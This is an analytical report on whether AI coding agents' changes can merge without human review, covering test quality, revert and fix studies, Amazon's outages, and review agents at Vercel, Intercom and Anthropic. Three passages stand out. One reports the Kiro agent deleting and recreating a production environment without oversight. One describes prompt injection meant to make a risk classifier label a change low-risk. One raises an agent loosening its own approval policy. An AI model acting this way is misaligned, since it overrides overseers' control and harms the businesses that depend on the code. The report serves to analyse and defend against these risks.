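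By this measure, agents' tests compare quite well with people's. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), the average mutation score was 75.2% for Claude, 64.7% for Cursor, 54.6% for Codex and 56.6% for people. Claude's tests ran 90.5% of the lines, so coverage alone would have overstated their quality. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) compared Claude's tests with two collections of human-written tests using four methods, two of which used mutants, and also found them broadly comparable. Scores in *TestSuiteBench* were much lower, probably because working from a specification is harder than working from existing code.

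But tests written for existing code can be very sensitive to changes in it without showing that the original code was right. The date function's tests now have a mutation score of 100%, yet the function still gives the American bookkeeper the wrong date on a British invoice. It also treats an account with no country as American, which none of the ten mutants reveals.

Improving the tests automatically could even make this harder to discover. MuTAP, an earlier system that *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* describes, gives a language model the surviving mutants and prompts it for tests that detect them, until none survive. *Adversarial Test-Hardening* discards any new test that fails on the unaltered program, assuming that the program is correct and the test is wrong. Nobody has established that an agent's unreviewed change is correct. A test that expects the right date on the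 bookkeeper's invoice would fail, and this filter would discard it.

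## What has happened to agent-written code after it was merged?

When a merged change turns out to be wrong, a team can revert it by merging another change that undoes it, or keep it and merge a follow-up fix. Suppose the date fix works for most British customers but fails on old accounts with no country. A revert would bring back the wrong dates for everyone, so the invoicing company would probably write a follow-up fix. Researchers have counted both reverts and follow-up fixes in public repositories, and how agents seem to compare with people depends on which count is used.

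### Reverts

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from AIDev, dating from December 2024 to July 2025. Five agents wrote 33,596 of them and people wrote 4,027. For each merged request, Kraishan searched the next 90 days of commits to the file it changed most for messages that looked like reverts. The search found one for 11.5% of people's merged requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The differences between the human rate and those for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code could be due to chance. The rate for all five agents together was about 7.7%, but Codex supplied three-quarters of their merged requests. Without Codex, the rate was 13%.

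This method may count reverts unrelated to the pull request. If twenty developers edit the file that contains the date function, one of them may well revert something else in it within three months. Kraishan doesn't describe a check for this, so the true rates could be much lower for everyone. The search also misses cases where a developer rewrites the bad code under a message like "tidy up dates".

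The large sample makes the comparison of revert rates between Codex and people look stronger than it is. All the human pull requests come from 810 repositories where agents were also active. Those repositories contain only 9,750 agent pull requests, but the comparison includes 17,756 from Codex alone, so at least 8,000 of Codex's come from repositories with no human pull requests in the sample. If many of those repositories are small projects that rarely revert anything, Codex's revert rate would be low whatever the quality of its code.

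### Follow-up fixes

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later fixes to merged agent code. It studied 4,505 merged agent pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars, all of which could be followed for a full 30 days. A later pull request counted as a possible fix if it merged in the same repository within those 30 days, had the dataset's bug-fix label, and edited at least one of the same files. The study ignored files that nearly every change touches, such as changelogs.

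By this rule, 22.9% of the agents' pull requests had a possible fix. Many of these were coincidences, such as a repair to an older bug in the same file. Two researchers judged 50 pairs by hand and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the rest, accepting a pair only if the later change repaired something specific that the earlier one had introduced. This reduced the share of pull requests with a fix to 4.5%. When one researcher checked a further sample, about 90% of the fixes the model had accepted were genuine, which would lower the figure to 4.1%.

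Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people over a shorter period that covered both groups. In that period, 3.68% of 2,012 agent pull requests got a verified fix, against 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. They then compared the two groups within each of the 218 repositories where both appeared, so that a few projects with many bugs couldn't distort the result. The odds of getting a fix were 1.62 times as high for an agent's change as for a person's, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39. Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week.

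This comparison may be unfair to the agents. The researchers looked for fixes only among the pull requests in their dataset, and Kraishan describes AIDev's human requests as a sample, so the study would miss any fix that a person wrote outside that sample. People wrote 89% of the fixes found for human changes but only 27% of those found for agents' changes. The study would therefore miss proportionally more fixes to human code, which could explain some of the gap.

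The agent product that wrote the faulty change also wrote the fix in 69.6% of cases. People wrote a larger share of the fixes for Codex than for any other agent, at 38.4%. If a company merges agents' work automatically, agents may therefore do most of the repairs too, although somebody still has to notice the faults.

The study also found that, among pull requests in the same repository that changed a similar number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of getting a fix later. A merge rule could therefore use the number of commits as a warning sign. The extra commits may simply reflect a harder task, but the result fits the earlier calculation of how repeated attempts can make a passing test weaker evidence.

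### How can Codex have the fewest reverts and the most fixes?

The table puts the two studies side by side, with the number of merged requests in brackets.

| Author | Revert within 90 days (Kraishan) | Verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% (17,756) | 5.5% (2,049) |
| Cursor | 11.4% (946) | 5.2% (153) |
| Devin | 14.5% (2,185) | 3.7% (1,519) |
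| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% (2,094) | 3.5% (721) |
| Claude Code | 10.5% (267) | 3.2% (63) |
| People | 11.5% (3,035) | 2.3% (4,063) |

The fix rate for people covers only the shorter shared period, when the agents' combined rate was 3.7%.

Teams can respond to a defective change by either reverting or fixing it, so a low rate of one can accompany a high rate of the other. Suppose that ten in every 100 changes are defective, whether Codex or a person wrote them. If teams revert six of the people's changes and fix four, but revert three of Codex's and fix seven, then Codex has half the revert rate and nearly twice the fix rate with the same number of defects. This could happen if developers find it easier to ask an agent for a fix than to undo its work and start again. Neither study tested this explanation, because neither counted both outcomes for the same pull requests.

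A change that breaks the program for everyone is likely to be reverted, while one that works in the main case and fails in a rare one usually needs a fix instead. Many of the faulty patches in the SWE-bench re-grading failed only in rare cases. If most of agents' mistakes are like that, counting fixes will find more of them than counting reverts.

The studies also followed changes for different periods, one for 90 days and the other for 30, in overlapping but different sets of repositories. Only Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people within the same repository. They also checked whether each fix concerned the earlier change, which makes their count more trustworthy despite the problem with the human sample.

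Neither study could make the tasks equal, because developers choose which agent to use for each task. They may give Devin a risky migration and Codex a correction to an error message. The typical Codex and Devin pull requests in Kraishan's data were about the same size (63 and 61 changed lines), so size alone doesn't explain why one agent's revert rate was more than twice the other's, but changes of the same size can carry very different risks.

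Both fix rates are far below the 15 to 20% of accepted benchmark patches that stronger tests showed to be wrong. The figures are compatible because a defect leads to a fix only after someone runs into it, reports it and thinks it worth repairing, and few bugs in rare cases will be fixed within 30 days. People had also rejected some of the worst changes before the merge. The 4.5% is best understood as the share of merged changes with a fault that somebody noticed and repaired quickly, and the share with any fault is presumably higher.

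### Problems that nobody has reported yet

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find some faults before a user does. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) studied 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python repositories. They ran an analyser called SonarQube on the code before and after each merge to identify new problems.

About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new problem. Of the 1,190 new problems, 1,059 were code smells, which are signs of poor design such as repeated text or a function too tangled to follow easily. Another 83 were security hotspots, meaning code that deserves a security review but may be harmless, such as a weak encryption method. Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube put 41 of them in its most severe class.

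Nearly half of the bugs were calls that passed a function the wrong number of arguments. Python normally raises an error when it reaches such a call, so either these were false alarms or, more worryingly, no test had run those lines successfully before the merge. Checking for this mistake automatically takes little effort, so a team that merges without review has no good reason to skip it.

The totals depend heavily on a few large changes. A single Cursor pull request accounted for 233 of the 1,190 problems. The differences between agents mostly disappeared when Cynthia and colleagues adjusted for the number of lines changed. They had no human pull requests for comparison, so their results don't show that agents write worse code than people.

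Kraishan did make such a comparison for security, by searching added code for suspicious patterns such as a password written directly into the program. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, and a longer change is more likely to contain a suspicious line. These low rates are compatible with the poor results on SusVibes, because all of its tasks were security-sensitive. A search for patterns also can't detect a missing permission check like the one in Home Assistant.

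### A company that doubled its output

The public data end in mid-2025. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a private company between January 2024 and April 2026. The unnamed company sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

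The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and by then the company labelled about 90% of requests as AI-authored. The median request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, and the reviewers couldn't keep up. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

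The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise, and if anything it fell slightly. That is encouraging, since a sudden drop in quality should have raised it. But a constant share of a growing total still means more reverts. If 2% of pull requests are reverts, a company that grows from 1,000 pull requests a month to 3,100 goes from 20 reverts to 62, and each reverted change may have caused somebody trouble before it was removed.

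The revert share is also weak evidence about AI-written code in particular, because it counts how many requests were reverts without tracing each one to the change it undid. AI-labelled requests were less likely to be reverts, but that only describes who wrote the reverts, and programmers can create one with a button. The company could in principle have reverted AI-written changes more often than others without this measure showing it.

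The evidence on bug fixes is also indirect. In a study by He and colleagues, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository in the week or two after merging an AI-labelled change. However, the researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out problems such as outages or code that is harder to maintain.

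Late in the study, the company began approving some pull requests automatically after an AI review, which is closer to unattended merging than anything in the public data. The revert figures combine these requests with all the others, so nobody can tell whether the automatically approved changes were reverted more or less often. The company was also an unusually favourable place to try this, with no limit on AI spending and many new repositories.

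### What did people filter out before the merge?

None of these studies measures what would happen if tests alone decided which changes to merge. In the public data, people chose the tasks and turned down many of the resulting pull requests. In Kraishan's sample, they merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, 54% of Devin's and 43% of Copilot's. The revert and fix rates cover only the changes that people merged.

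This filtering could have a large effect. If 100 Copilot pull requests pass their tests and people merge 43, they would later revert about five of those at Copilot's measured rate. If a quarter of the 57 rejected requests were also defective, merging everything that passed would add about 14 bad changes, making 19 in 100 merges instead of five in 43. The one-quarter figure is only illustrative, but METR's maintainers did find defects in some passing changes.

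However, human review was often light. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that 79% of merged AI-assisted pull requests had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Developers who didn't own the code they were changing got AI-assisted requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. If many of these contributors merged without reading the change, some of the measured outcomes already come from something close to unattended merging.

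These findings also may not apply to newer agents. Every public study here covers agents from the first seven months of 2025 or slightly earlier, and newer models do better on most of the benchmarks in the preceding sections. Companies such as Anthropic and Vercel have published revert figures for their own more recent code, but outsiders can't check those figures as they can check AIDev.

### Amazon's outages

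Outages show how much harm a bad change did, which reverts and fixes do not. Press reports have twice linked outages at Amazon to its AI tools, but Amazon disputes both accounts.

The first case is an outage in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes without oversight, and that it had decided to delete and recreate an environment. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, a summary of the newspaper's report. The newspaper also said that the tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that nobody had to review what they did.

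Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool or manual action. It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. But it announced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

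Both sides accept that AI tools were involved and that access controls were too loose. Amazon told Reuters that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", The Decoder reports. The two sides disagree about whether to blame the agent or the person who gave it that access. In both accounts, the trouble began without a pull request. The agent reportedly acted directly on a running system, so better tests or stricter branch protection would not have stopped it.

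The second case is from March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. During one of them, customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the competing accounts. The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for an internal meeting. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and the later version left this out. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

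Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon put most of the blame on systems that let one mistake spread too far, and described the cause as unrelated to AI. That description is hard to reconcile with its own account of the bad advice. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

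A merge probably contributed to the six-hour outage, because Amazon attributed it to an erroneous code deployment, according to Tom's Hardware. But if Amazon's statement is accurate, a person wrote that code. Amazon doesn't say whether the engineer in the wiki incident merged a change or acted on the system in some other way. The published accounts therefore don't show that an agent-written change passed its tests, was merged and caused any of these outages.

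Whatever the cause, Amazon seems to have responded by asking for more human review. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of Amazon's most important systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. Because this applied to every change, it doesn't necessarily contradict Amazon's denial that it made a special rule for engineers who use AI.

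## What do review agents and risk rules add to the tests?

Requiring two human reviews for every change, as Amazon reportedly did, would use up much of the time that coding agents save. Other companies instead let an AI system approve the changes that look safe, so that people have more time to review the rest.

Suppose the invoicing company sets up such a system, and the date fix arrives with its tests passing. A classifier, usually a language model with written instructions, reads the changed lines and labels their risk. Fixed rules can override the label, for example by sending every change in the payment code to a person. One or more review agents then look for bugs, and other agents check their findings and discard those that appear wrong. If the risk is low and no finding remains open, the system follows the company's policy and submits the approval that branch protection requires.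 Otherwise it asks a person to review the change.

Review agents' findings need checking because language models report many bugs that don't exist. When engineers at Cloudflare first asked a model to find bugs in a change, it invented syntax errors and suggested adding error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the replacement system, in which up to seven specialised reviewers cover areas such as security and performance, and a coordinating agent removes duplicates and judges how serious each finding is. The system approves clean changes and blocks merges over serious problems.

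A risk label is a prediction of how much harm a change could do if it were faulty, while a review is a search for faults. Vercel, which hosts websites, has published unusually detailed results, mostly about risk labels.

### Vercel's low-risk changes

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. The repository gets over 400 pull requests a week, and until recently a person had to approve every one. By Vercel's count, an agent now approves and merges 58% of them with no human reviewer.

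The classifier, a Gemini model, reads each pull request's changed lines, title and description. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure are high-risk and always go to a person. Styling, tests, documentation, refactoring and code behind a switched-off feature flag are low-risk. The model must quote the lines that support its label before giving it, and defaults to "low" if it finds no evidence of risk. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is high-risk whatever the model's label, and changes to certain folders always require a human reviewer. The classifier labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high-risk, but almost no changes to styling or documentation. Each assessment costs about five cents.

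Vercel introduced the system in stages. At first the labels had no effect, and the team spent about three weeks adjusting the instructions. Engineers then saw the labels and could report mistakes. A "low" label counted as an approval only after that stage. The team had decided in advance to stop if the revert rate tripled from its usual 1.7%, if rollbacks tripled, or if engineers turned against the experiment.

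During the experiment, 671 low-risk pull requests merged without review, and the team reverted none of them. People reviewed another 513 low-risk pull requests, and the team reverted two. Vercel fairly concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference, but the engineers chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed and may have picked the ones they were least sure about. Zero reverts in 671 is also compatible with a true revert rate of up to 0.6%. Vercel doesn't report follow-up fixes, which might have revealed faults that the reverts didn't.

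Changes in both groups were reverted far less often than the usual 1.7%, so the classifier evidently picks out changes that seldom go wrong. That selection probably explains most of the good result. The approval Vercel describes depends on the risk label, not on a search for bugs, although Vercel says an agent "reviews" these changes.

The human review that the agent replaced was often light. Over half of the approvals in this repository carried no comment, and reviewers approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes, though that may be enough time for a small change such as a new colour. The only rollback that involved an incident came from a change to how the site redirects visitors, which a person had approved even though the classifier labelled it high-risk. After the experiment began, each reviewer had about five pull requests a week instead of 13, and the share of high-risk reviews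 that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers may have raised more concerns because they had more time, or because the warning labels showed them what to look for.

An attacker could try to fool the classifier with prompt injection, meaning text hidden in the change that instructs the model to label it low-risk. Vercel removes invisible characters, gives the classifier no tools and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. It says the worst case is that one low-risk change gets approved automatically. This seems too optimistic, since an attacker would be trying to make a dangerous change look low-risk. A person would still have to review changes to the protected folders, however.

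### Intercom and Claude Ship

Intercom's system does look for bugs. The company's *AI is approving our pull requests* explains that separate agents check, among other things, the description, whether the code matches it, the logic and the safety of the change. They also trace how a change affects other parts of the program. In a trial on old pull requests, the system flagged a one-line wording change. The engineers assumed it was wrong, then found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. The system doesn't approve large pull requests, so engineers have to split them up. By the company's figures, it approves over 19% of all pull requests with no human reviewer.

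Intercom reverted none of the 100 or so pull requests in its pilot, so by the rule of three the true revert rate could still be as high as about 3%. In the first four weeks of wider use, the system approved another 497 pull requests that Claude had written, but the company doesn't say how many of those it reverted.

Intercom reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. This tenfold difference is hard to trust because the comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. Agents are now involved in over 93% of pull requests, so the changes that people still write by hand may be unusual. Intercom also closely resembles the unnamed customer-support company that He and colleagues studied. If they are the same company, these figures may share that study's weakness of recording who wrote the revert rather than who wrote the code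 it undid. Intercom doesn't explain how it matched reverts to the original changes.

Anthropic now sells a similar system, Claude Ship, announced on 23 November 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic's Claude Ship Takes On The Work That Happens After AI Writes*. One agent reviews pull requests, another fixes failing checks and responds to comments, and a third, Claude Approvals, applies a policy that the team writes in ordinary language and stores in the repository. If GitHub's auto-merge is enabled and the policy allows it, a change can merge without human intervention, according to the documentation cited in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). When the reviewing agent launched earlier that year, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call".

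The invoicing company's policy might let Claude approve edits to help pages if the review has no open findings, and send anything that touches invoices, payments or the policy file to a person. If the policy file weren't on that list, an agent might be able to loosen the rules for its own later changes.

Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode, which shows the team what the system would have decided before its approval counts. The team can then look for changes that the system would have approved but people rejected or later reverted. If people approve most changes without much thought, though, agreement with them is weak evidence, and the team would learn more by planting known bugs. Anthropic's security team does something similar. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that his colleagues try to slip malicious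 changes past new review agents, which only post comments for human approval until they have earned trust. People also check a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted towards riskier code.

Anthropic says its Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it reverted fell by over 40%. The Tech Portal notes that nobody has independently checked these figures. Even if they are right, doubling the merges and cutting the share reverted by 40% would still increase the total number of reverts by about 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

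The improvement may also have little to do with automatic approval. In ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, Anthropic describes Claude's review as "one layer of a broader process". @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of an Anthropic blog post, lists the other layers. Low-risk changes need no human approval, medium-risk changes need one and high-risk changes need two, and a second classifier can require human approval even when the risk label doesn't. Every finding blocks the merge until someone resolves it, and new behaviour usually goes to Anthropic's own employees first. The team doesn't yet have a mechanism to tighten approvals automatically if reverts or incidents rise, and its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval.

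Anthropic warns that Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". Cursor sells comparable approval agents and states in its documentation, reproduced by Tech Dev Notes (2026), that they don't replace a full code review.

### How many bugs do review agents find?

Researchers test review agents by giving them pull requests that introduced a known bug, without mentioning the bug, and checking whether any of their comments identify it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* did this with 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Developers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and the other half afterwards. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five most important comments. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

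Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that developers had caught before the merge, but only 64.2% of those they found later. The lower figure is more relevant to unattended merging, because those bugs had got past the project's own checks. Results were also up to 25.5% lower on private code from one large company, partly because more of its bugs required knowledge of the wider project. The agents did worse on large, mixed changes and on bug fixes, which is a problem for the invoicing company. They spent most of their time reading and rarely ran the code.

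Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, got much lower results on 174 pull requests from Python projects. Their best reviewers found about a third of the known defects, though nearly half of the high-severity ones. The reviewers used older or smaller models, and some made only a single pass over the changed lines, which probably explains much of the difference. The commercial product in the study, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the known defects, but 78% of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by its comments would probably be quite satisfied with it.

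Clinton estimates that Anthropic's current automated processes would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

| Reviewer | Bugs it had to find | Share found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Caught before the merge, open source | 79.6% | *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* |
| Claude Opus 5 | Found after the merge, open source | 64.2% | *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* |
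| GPT-5.2, revising its own review | Known defects in Python projects | 33.0% | Pereira and colleagues |
| Gemini Code Assist | Known defects in Python projects | 8.1% | Pereira and colleagues |
| Anthropic's automated processes | Behind past claude.ai incidents | About a third | Clinton (company figure) |

False alarms are harder to measure. These two benchmarks can't measure how often an agent would block a correct change, because every pull request in them contains a bug. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked under 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, but they may not have marked every incorrect one. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found that developers adopted agents' suggestions significantly less often than people's.

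Even a reviewer with a low error rate can block many correct changes when any open finding can stop a merge. If it makes five comments on a correct change, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting a bug that isn't there, it will wrongly block the change 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). A reviewer that needed stronger evidence before reporting a bug would block fewer correct changes but would probably miss more bugs.

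An agent that wrote a change tends to act on every review comment, however trivial. @IT describes an Anthropic pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review and correction in one night. About 59% of the code that the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so the reviewer had been finding old bugs a few at a time. Anthropic then changed its rules for repeated reviews, and the share of its pull requests that passed in one round rose from 65% to 78%. Fewer rounds save time, but they don't show that the reviewer misses fewer bugs. An approval can also become weaker evidence if the author keeps editing until the reviewer stops objecting, just as a passing test did after repeated attempts.

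### Does the reviewer miss the same bugs as the tests?

In the earlier example, 300 of an agent's 1,000 changes were defective, and 120 of those, or 40%, passed the tests. If a review agent misses half of these 120, then 60 defective changes merge, which is 20% of the 300. If it tends to miss the same defects as the coding agent and so misses 80% of the 120, then 96 merge, or 32%.

Suppose too that the reviewer approves every correct change. With tests alone, 85% of the merged changes were correct. A reviewer that misses half of the false passes raises this to 92%, but one that misses 80% raises it only to 88%.

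A reviewer's overall detection rate doesn't show which of these results to expect. Suppose it misses 54 of the 180 defects that the tests catch and 96 of the 120 that they don't. It has then missed 150 of the 300, so a benchmark of ordinary defects would give it a detection rate of 50%. Yet it still lets 32% of all the defects through, because it does well mainly on the ones that the tests would have caught without it. The company needs to know the reviewer's miss rate on false passes:

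P(defect merges) = P(defect passes tests) × P(reviewer misses it, given that it passed)

The author and the reviewer share blind spots partly because they often have the same information. In the case of the American bookkeeper, the pull request's description would say that British accounts write the day first. The code would match the description, so the reviewer would approve it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found cases where review agents trusted misleading descriptions. Using a different model for the review would help little unless it had more information, as with a second agent writing the tests.

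Similar training may be another reason. Clinton argues that several narrowly focused review agents are better than one general agent because "they do not share biases and blindspots", but he gives no measurements. Separate instructions and context should make some difference, though agents running on the same model probably still share some blind spots.

In the *Lights-off* benchmark, using multiple agents improved detection by only 4.7%, at 5.55 times the cost. If two reviewers each miss 28% of bugs independently, together they should miss only about 8%, an improvement of 20 percentage points. The much smaller gain is some indirect evidence that the agents mostly missed the same bugs. The comparison is rough, because the agents may have divided the work between them and the benchmark counted only the top five comments. Changing the instructions to encourage more exploration of the code improved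 detection by 5.8% and raised the cost by only 10%.

A company can measure the overlap on its own code by collecting changes that passed every required check but later turned out to be wrong, then running the reviewer on each as if it were new. @IT reports that the Claude Code team has built such a collection from its own reverts and incidents and tests its reviewer on it every day. If Clinton's estimate of a third held for the invoicing company's false passes, the reviewer would miss two-thirds of them, and about 27% of all defects would still merge.

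### Is human inspection obsolete?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents can now do everything teams want from code review more cheaply, including finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping colleagues aware of changes. The paper relies on earlier research and offers no new experiment.

He first argues that human review is weak. Studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements, and seldom catch deep errors of logic. He expects them to do even worse with agents' code, which looks plausible, passes its tests and takes too long to read carefully. Agents also write code faster than people can review it, so the queue grows and reviewers have less time for each change. Requiring people to review everything agents write therefore gives up much of the agents' speed for very little assurance.

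Monperrus also argues that human review becomes harder to justify as agents improve, because reviewers find fewer bugs but spend as much time looking. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for a response. He thinks the bugs left in routine changes are already not worth the time it takes to look for them.

Vercel's silent approvals support what he says about human review, but his evidence that agents do better is weaker. He relies partly on SWE-bench scores, which measure how well agents write fixes and count false passes as successes. He also cites an earlier model, CodeReviewer, whose comments were often comparable to those of trained reviewers. But Pereira and colleagues point out that such benchmarks score comments by how closely they match a person's wording, whether or not they identify a defect. He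 also calls agent reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic reports that its reviews take about 20 minutes on average, and its reviewer kept finding different old bugs in the same pull request.

Monperrus anticipates the objection that review agents will miss defects, and proposes that several agents, perhaps based on different models, should have to agree before a merge. He accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of vulnerabilities it tends to write, and suggests specialised security reviewers. He also concedes that prompt injection has no complete defence. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel designs and regulated code where a named person must be accountable. His proposal is therefore fairly close to Anthropic's risk levels, and less radical than his title suggests.

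Crosley, in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, accepts that agents can replace the person who reads a change line by line, but does not accept that review is over. Others dispute that agents can replace that person. Vaughan (2026), in *The End of Code Review?*, cites the c-CRAB benchmark, in which review agents together handled only about 40% of real review tasks. Pereira and colleagues conclude from their own results that agents should "assist human reviewers, not gate merges".

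These results don't show that people would do better, because neither Pereira and colleagues nor the *Lights-off* benchmark had people review the same pull requests under ordinary working conditions. An agent that finds a third of the defects may still be more useful than a colleague who approves after two minutes. Giving that colleague an agent's review doesn't necessarily help. *Lights-off* cites a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-generated reviews found more minor problems, but didn't find additional serious ones or save time. The merge decision depends mainly on how many further defects a person would catch after the tests and the review agent have finished.

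### When is human review worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that a change is defective if it merges without human review, and p′ the probability if a person reviews it first. Let L be the average loss from a defect and c the cost of the review. Without the review, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected cost is p′ × L + c. The company should skip the review when

(p − p′) × L < c

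If a review costs $100 and lowers the chance of a defect from 3% to 2%, the company should skip it when a defect would cost less than $10,000 ($100 / 0.01). A wrong date on a help page would cost far less, but a fault that charged thousands of customers twice could easily cost more.

The rule depends on how much the review lowers the risk, so a high risk doesn't by itself justify a review. If 10% of an agent's changes are defective but the reviewer would catch none of them, the review wastes money, and the company should improve the tests or stop merging that agent's work.

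For Vercel's low-risk changes, the upper limit on the revert rate without review was 0.6%. Even if the true rate was that high and human review would have prevented every revert, skipping review at $100 each would have saved money as long as the average revert cost less than about $17,000. This estimate counts only defects that led to a revert, but it supports Vercel's decision to skip review for changes to styling and documentation.

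The company can apply the same rule to a review agent. Anthropic's review agent cost $15 to $25 per review at launch, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. At $20 each, reviewing the 806 changes that passed the tests in the earlier example would cost about $16,000. That is roughly $270 per defect caught if the agent finds half of the false passes, and $670 if it finds a fifth.

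Estimating p and p′ takes a lot of data. If the true rates were 3% and 2%, a company that randomly assigned changes to human review or no review would need about 3,800 in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It also has to estimate L separately for different kinds of change, because a few rare, costly ones can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose the invoicing company merges 1,000 changes a month, and a $100 human review lowers the chance of a defect by one percentage point for all of them:

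| Type of change | Number | Loss per defect | Loss that review prevents | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and styling | 900 | $500 | $4,500 | $90,000 |
| Ordinary features | 90 | $20,000 | $18,000 | $9,000 |
| Payments and permissions | 10 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |

The ten changes to payments and permissions account for over 80% of the preventable loss. If the company applied the rule using the average loss of $12,250 for every change, it would review all 1,000, for a net gain of $22,500 a month. If it reviewed only the 100 changes in the last two rows, it would gain $108,000.

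The classifier's mistakes on rare changes therefore matter a lot. If it mislabelled 8% of the payment and permission changes as low-risk, as Vercel's does with security changes, the company would lose an average of $8,000 a month that human review would have saved. That is more than it loses by leaving all 900 wording and styling changes unreviewed.

A clean record on a few hundred changes gives little information about such losses. Suppose one apparently low-risk change in 10,000 causes a $5 million loss that a human reviewer would have prevented. The average loss is then $500 per change, five times the cost of a review, but a sample of 671 changes has only about a 6.5% chance of including such a change. The company could reduce L by limiting how many customers a new version reaches at first.

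Fixed rules are a sensible precaution here because they don't depend on a language model's judgement. A rule can send every change in the payment folder to a person, for example, but it can still miss a dangerous change elsewhere. If the payment code uses the date function to decide when to charge customers, the date fix belongs in the last row of the table, even though it is outside the payment folder.

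## Who authorised the merge, and what may the agent's credentials do?

If the invoicing company's rules require a person to approve the date fix, the company should be able to show afterwards that one did. That is difficult when agents use developers' logins, because GitHub records only which account reviewed the code, which version it reviewed, the verdict and the time.

### Why should a second person approve a change?

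Having one person make a change and another approve it is a form of separation of duties. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* gives two reasons for the practice: a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and a second person reduces errors. NIST, the US standards agency, emphasises the first reason and adds that staff who administer access to a system shouldn't also administer its audits.

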